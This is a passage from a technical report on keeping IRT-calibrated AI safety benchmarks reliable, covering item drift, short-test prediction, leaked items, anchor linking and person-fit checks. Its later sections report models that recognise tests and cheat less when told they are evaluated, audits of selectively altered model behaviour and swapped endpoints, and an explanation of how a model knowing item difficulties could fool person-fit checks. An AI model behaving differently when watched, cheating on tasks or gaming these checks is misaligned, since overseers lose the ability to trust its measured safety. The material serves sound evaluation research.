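For an item with a = 2 and b = 1, and a group with m = 1 and s = 0.5, the new values are b′ = 0 and a′ = 1. The item now looks easier and half as steep, but a′(θ′ − b′) equals a(θ − b), so every model has the same chance of passing as before. The rescaling causes errors only if someone compares θ values from the two calibrations.

A worse problem is that items can change their order of difficulty, which rescaling the old difficulty estimates can't correct. For example, older models can't read a harmful request written in a cipher, so they give a confused reply that the judge counts as safe, and the item looks easy. Newer models can decode the request, and some of them comply even though they are stricter on everything else.

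Discrimination depends even more on the models, because it measures how well an item's results agree with those on other items across those particular models. In the split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the items with the highest discrimination lost a quarter to a third of it. Newer models differ from older ones more than the two random halves differed from each other.

### When the new model is better than the old ones

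Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how this affects short tests. They compared 11 methods of predicting a full-suite score on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They first picked the calibration models at random, so the new models resembled them. They then calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points for six of the methods.

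| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Better models, 50 items | Better models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| p-IRT mixed with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression was among the best methods for models similar to the calibration models, but among the worst for models better than them. It learns from the calibration models how short-test scores relate to full-test scores, and it pulls its predictions toward those models' average. If that average is 50% and the slope is 0.7, a new model that passes 90% of the short test gets a predicted full-test score of 50 + 0.7 × 40 = 78%. Adding items to the short test barely reduces this error, because it is a bias rather than noise.

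The two methods based on item response theory did much better, but still slightly worse than a plain average of random items. They can place a new model at a higher θ than any calibration model had, but there is no calibration data to check whether their curves are accurate there. None of the 11 methods was an adaptive test. Adaptive selection would give a better model harder items, which should help if the bank has them. But calibration removes items that every model failed, and those might be the ones that distinguish between new models.

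AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that beat random sampling for better models, on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It uses random items and adjusts their average:

estimate = observed average + (1 − n/N) × (predicted average on unused items − predicted average on used items)

Here n is the number of items used and N is the number in the suite. Say a model passes 80% of 50 random items from a suite of 1,000. The program predicts from the other models' results that the model would pass 79% of those 50 and 83% of the rest. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest, so the estimate becomes 80 + 0.95 × 4 = 83.8%. An error that affects both predictions equally cancels out, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise without biasing it much. For better models, AIPW reduced the error by only about 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200.

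Zhang and colleagues conclude that randomly sampling twice as many items beats every method, even for similar models. This holds easily for better models, but their averages don't quite support it for similar ones, where estimates from 100 random items were off by 3.3 points and estimates from 50 random items with regression were off by 2.9.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) pick items that predict the full score without duplicating one another, then predict that score with a regression that also accounts for pairs of items. With 30 or more calibration models, their method beat the others they tried on pass-or-fail benchmarks. But its predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, and they advise against using their subsets on models much better or worse than the calibration models.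 They also found that the AIPW approach works best for stronger models. When they held out whole families of models, their own method was still generally ahead, but by less.

Many tests don't involve frontier models. A developer who follows one training run, or compares small variants of a model, is mostly testing systems like those already in the data. An auditor whose next assignment is the strongest model yet built can't rely on that similarity.

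All of these are ability benchmarks. On a safety benchmark, the equivalent of a better model is one that is stricter or more truthful than any model in the calibration set. Spagliardi et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. both chose their test models at random, so the savings they report are for new models that resemble old ones. Both groups could use their existing data to check models that differ more from the old ones, by calibrating on the older models and testing the newest.

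### The same items in another language

Translating the items while keeping the models the same provides a separate check on how stable the item parameters are. In November 2026, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reported item parameters, calibrated separately for each language, for school mathematics problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven. About 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered each set.

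With the 2PL, the rank correlation of item difficulties between two languages averaged about 0.48 on the mathematics problems and 0.47 on MMLU. For discriminations, it averaged only about 0.10. Noise doesn't seem to be the main cause of this low correlation, because within one language, discriminations estimated from two halves of the models agreed well.

A correlation of 0.10 makes English discriminations nearly useless for choosing items in Swahili. Suppose the logarithm of the discrimination, a, has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both languages. An item two standard deviations above average in English is 2.7 times as steep as a typical item and has 7.4 times the peak information. In Swahili, the same item would typically be about 1.1 times as steep and have 1.2 times the information.

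The study also kept the more informative half of the items and checked how well that half ranked models not used in calibration. On the mathematics problems, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.97 when items were chosen by difficulty alone and 0.95 when discrimination counted too. On MMLU, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.83. A perfect correlation from half the items is hard to believe, but choosing by difficulty alone did better on both benchmarks. A tester who has to use an item bank outside the setting it was calibrated in should therefore choose items by difficulty, or at least limit the influence of discrimination.

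Nobody seems to have repeated this with harmful requests. Item difficulties agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in business, the humanities and social science. What counts as an insult or a suspicious question varies more between cultures than arithmetic does, so difficulties in a refusal bank could well agree less across languages than they did in these benchmarks.

### Leaked items

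Once a benchmark is public, its items can end up in training data, by accident or on purpose. Later models then pass those items more often than their general tendencies would suggest. The higher pass rate can reflect a real improvement. If a developer trains a model to refuse a published request, and the model also refuses that request in other words, it has become safer. The test is misleading when the improvement is limited to the published wording.

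Leaked items distort the result of a short test more than that of a full suite. For example, a model with θ = 0 passes half of a 400-item suite in which every item has a = 2 and b = 0. If ten items leak and the model now passes all ten, its full-suite score rises from 50% to about 51%. If those ten are in a 25-item test, the model passes 17 or 18 of the 25 on average, and its estimated θ rises to about 0.40, which corresponds to a pass rate of 69%.

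Randomizing the selection spreads the risk of leaks across more items, and freshly generated items avoid it but must be calibrated. The simplest way to detect a leak is to keep some items private and compare a model's pass rates on the public and private items. If the two sets are equally difficult, and a model takes 100 items from each and passes about half, the gap between the two pass rates has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a lead of more than 14 points on the public items would be suspicious.

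### When to retire items and recalibrate

Each step in a maintenance plan needs a trigger. The thresholds below are judgment calls because no one seems to have published measurements of how quickly a safety item bank goes out of date.

| Trigger | Step |
|---|---|
| New models pass or fail an item far more often than its curve predicts | Suspend the item and read the responses |
| The item appears in training data, or models pass it but fail reworded versions | Retire it and write an unpublished replacement |
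| The strongest models reach the maximum test length before the target precision | Add items at their level |
| The judge, scoring rule or number of tries changes | Rescore or rerun the calibration models and calibrate again |
| A tenth of the bank is under suspension, or the short test clearly misses the full-suite scores of new models | Recalibrate with anchor items |

For the first trigger, the tester adds up the predicted chances of passing. If 12 new models each have a 42% chance of passing an item, about five should pass, with a standard deviation of √(12 × 0.42 × 0.58) = 1.7. If 11 pass, the result is 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number. A threshold of three standard deviations would cause roughly one false alarm in a bank of 500 items.

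When testers estimate a failure rate from a random sample of items, the pool they draw from should still include items that every new model passes, because removing them would make every model look worse.

Recalibrating on new models creates a new scale, and anchor items connect it to the old one. These are items that appear in both calibrations and should have kept their properties. Their difficulties show how to convert the new scale:

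b_old = A·b_new + B

A is the standard deviation of the anchors' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones, and B is set so that the anchors' converted difficulties have the same average as their old ones. The same formula converts θ, and dividing each new discrimination by A puts it on the old scale.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the units already match, so A = 1:

| Anchor | Old b | New b | Difference |
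|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 3 |

Four of the anchors give a B of 1, so the new models are on average one unit better than the old ones. The fifth has become two units easier than the rest and has probably leaked. Including it would raise B to 1.4 and make every new model look 0.4 units better than it is. The tester should drop anchors that are inconsistent with the others and calculate B again. Using more anchors also makes the link more precise. If each difference has a random error of 0.5, using 25 anchors reduces the error in B to 0.1.

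Choosing the anchors is difficult because it requires knowing which items have stayed the same. The cross-language study used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. This method works if most of the bank is sound. If all the anchors have leaked, they will agree perfectly with one another and the leak will look like progress in the models, so at least some anchors should be private.

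### Person-fit

Even a well-kept bank gives a misleading result if the model isn't behaving as it normally would. One sign is a strange pattern of responses. A model that resists sophisticated attacks but falls for clumsy ones may have an ordinary score, yet the 2PL would call its pattern very improbable. Statistics that measure this are called person-fit statistics, and the most common is l_z. It takes the logarithm of the probability of the model's responses, subtracts the value expected at the model's θ and divides by the standard deviation. For the 2PL this simplifies to

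l_z = Σ (x − P)·a(θ − b) / √( Σ P(1 − P)·[a(θ − b)]² )

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A strongly negative value means that the model failed easy items and passed hard ones.

Take a model with θ = 0 and four items with a = 1 and difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The chances of passing are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12, and the bottom of the fraction is 1.11. Each of these patterns has two passes and leads to the same θ:

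| b = −2 | b = −1 | b = 1 | b = 2 | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | fail | fail | 0.91 |
| fail | pass | fail | pass | −2.69 |
| fail | fail | pass | pass | −4.49 |

In the second row, failing the easiest item contributes (0 − 0.88) × 2 = −1.76 to the top of the fraction, and passing the hardest contributes another −1.76. The two middle items add 0.27 each. The sum is −2.99, and dividing by 1.11 gives −2.69.

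The formula also shows why l_z works poorly in adaptive tests. An adaptive test selects items whose difficulty is close to θ, so a(θ − b) is close to zero. The model is about equally likely to pass or fail these items, so no pattern of results is unusual and l_z can detect almost nothing. A tester who wants to use person-fit has to add some items that are clearly too easy or too hard for the model. A random sample from the bank would be enough, and it could also be used to estimate the failure rate.

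### What the August 2026 audits caught

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried person-fit on 196 HarmBench items. They used instructions to make models more cautious than usual, on every item in some runs and only on certain items in others. They flagged a run if its person-fit statistic, l_z, was at or below −0.87, a limit that also flags 10% of 171 models behaving normally.

| Change in behavior | Runs flagged | Share |
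|---|---|---|
| Only in one category of harm | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Only when a certain phrase appears | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| On every item | 11 of 31 | 35% |

A model that is selectively cautious produces odd patterns because it passes hard items in one place and fails easier ones elsewhere, but a model that is more cautious about everything looks like an ordinary strict model. The percentages are rough because each row has only about 30 runs. The true rate behind the 90% could be from about 74% to 98%.

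Comparing a model's new trait estimate with its earlier one does reveal uniform caution. If two short tests each have a standard error of 0.3, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 0.42, so a shift of more than about 0.83 is unlikely to be chance. The median shift was 1.69 for uniform changes and only 0.24 to 0.35 for selective ones. In the audits, comparing a 40-item test with the earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform changes. Flagging a run if either check raised an alarm caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind, but it also increases false alarms. If the second check had a false-alarm rate of 5% and were independent of the first, the two together would flag 14.5% of normal models.

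The third check compares individual responses and can reveal that a provider has put a different model behind the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent 500 items to 16 endpoints, matched the responses to stored ones, and identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind those endpoints. Two catalog entries disagreed with each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, less than either disagreed with itself in repeated runs, so they probably lead to the same model.

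A tester who compared only trait estimates would miss some substitutions. Among 8,911 pairs of models, 41 had estimates too close for a 40-item test to separate on any benchmark. Those pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 items over the whole collection. But comparing responses requires the same items each time. An adaptive test doesn't provide that, so the tester has to add a fixed block of items.

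The researchers also found an endpoint whose verdicts changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items in two months, when resampling predicted 2.0%. That looks like a new model or configuration. But the conclusion depends on the 2.0% prediction, because the median endpoint in the same study changed its verdicts on 25% of TruthfulQA items between repeated runs.

The models in these audits were following an instruction, and such models do nothing to hide the change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch. A model with access to the item difficulties could fail the hardest items and pass the rest, which would produce a normal l_z at any chosen θ.

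False alarms may also be more common in practice than 10%, because the researchers set the limit with models from the group they had used for calibration. An honest model of a new kind may well have an unusual pattern simply because the bank's item difficulties don't fit it. A low l_z is therefore a reason to read the responses, not proof of deception. The check against an earlier estimate finds nothing if the model behaved unnaturally in both tests.

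### Models that recognize a test

Models often say they recognize a test, and they also guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behavior as a result, according to *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026).

Anthropic looked inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three other recent Claude models were 32% to 36%. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the behavior changed or in which direction, which a tester needs to know.

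*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

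The effect can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. This may explain why a single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since that line also contained a hint about what the benchmark measured.

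A short test made up of distinctive items is probably more vulnerable than a long one to models guessing the purpose of its items. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of passing an item, and an 88% chance when it guesses the item's purpose, then guessing the purpose of 5% of the items in a full suite raises its score by about 2 points. Guessing the purpose of half the items in a ten-item test raises its score by 19 points.

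Calibration might favor items that models can recognize as tests. If some of the calibration models recognize an item as a test and others don't, the item can separate the models sharply and get a high discrimination. An adaptive test would then tend to select it, although it measures recognition more than safety. This is a conjecture, but a tester could check it by having people rate how test-like each item looks and comparing the ratings with the discriminations.

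Person-fit can reveal a model that recognizes only some of the items. If the model recognizes all of them, in this test and in earlier ones, none of the three audits will show anything unusual. The tester then needs evidence from outside the test. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining static tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and deployment. But monitoring may become less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

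A tester without access to real use can at least measure how much a model's answers change when the prompt states the purpose of the test, by giving each item once as written and once with a sentence saying what the item measures. If the added sentence changes 12 of 100 answers from unsafe to safe and two from safe to unsafe, the share of safe answers rises by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The model's θ then depends on whether the prompt states the test's purpose, and the tester should report both results.
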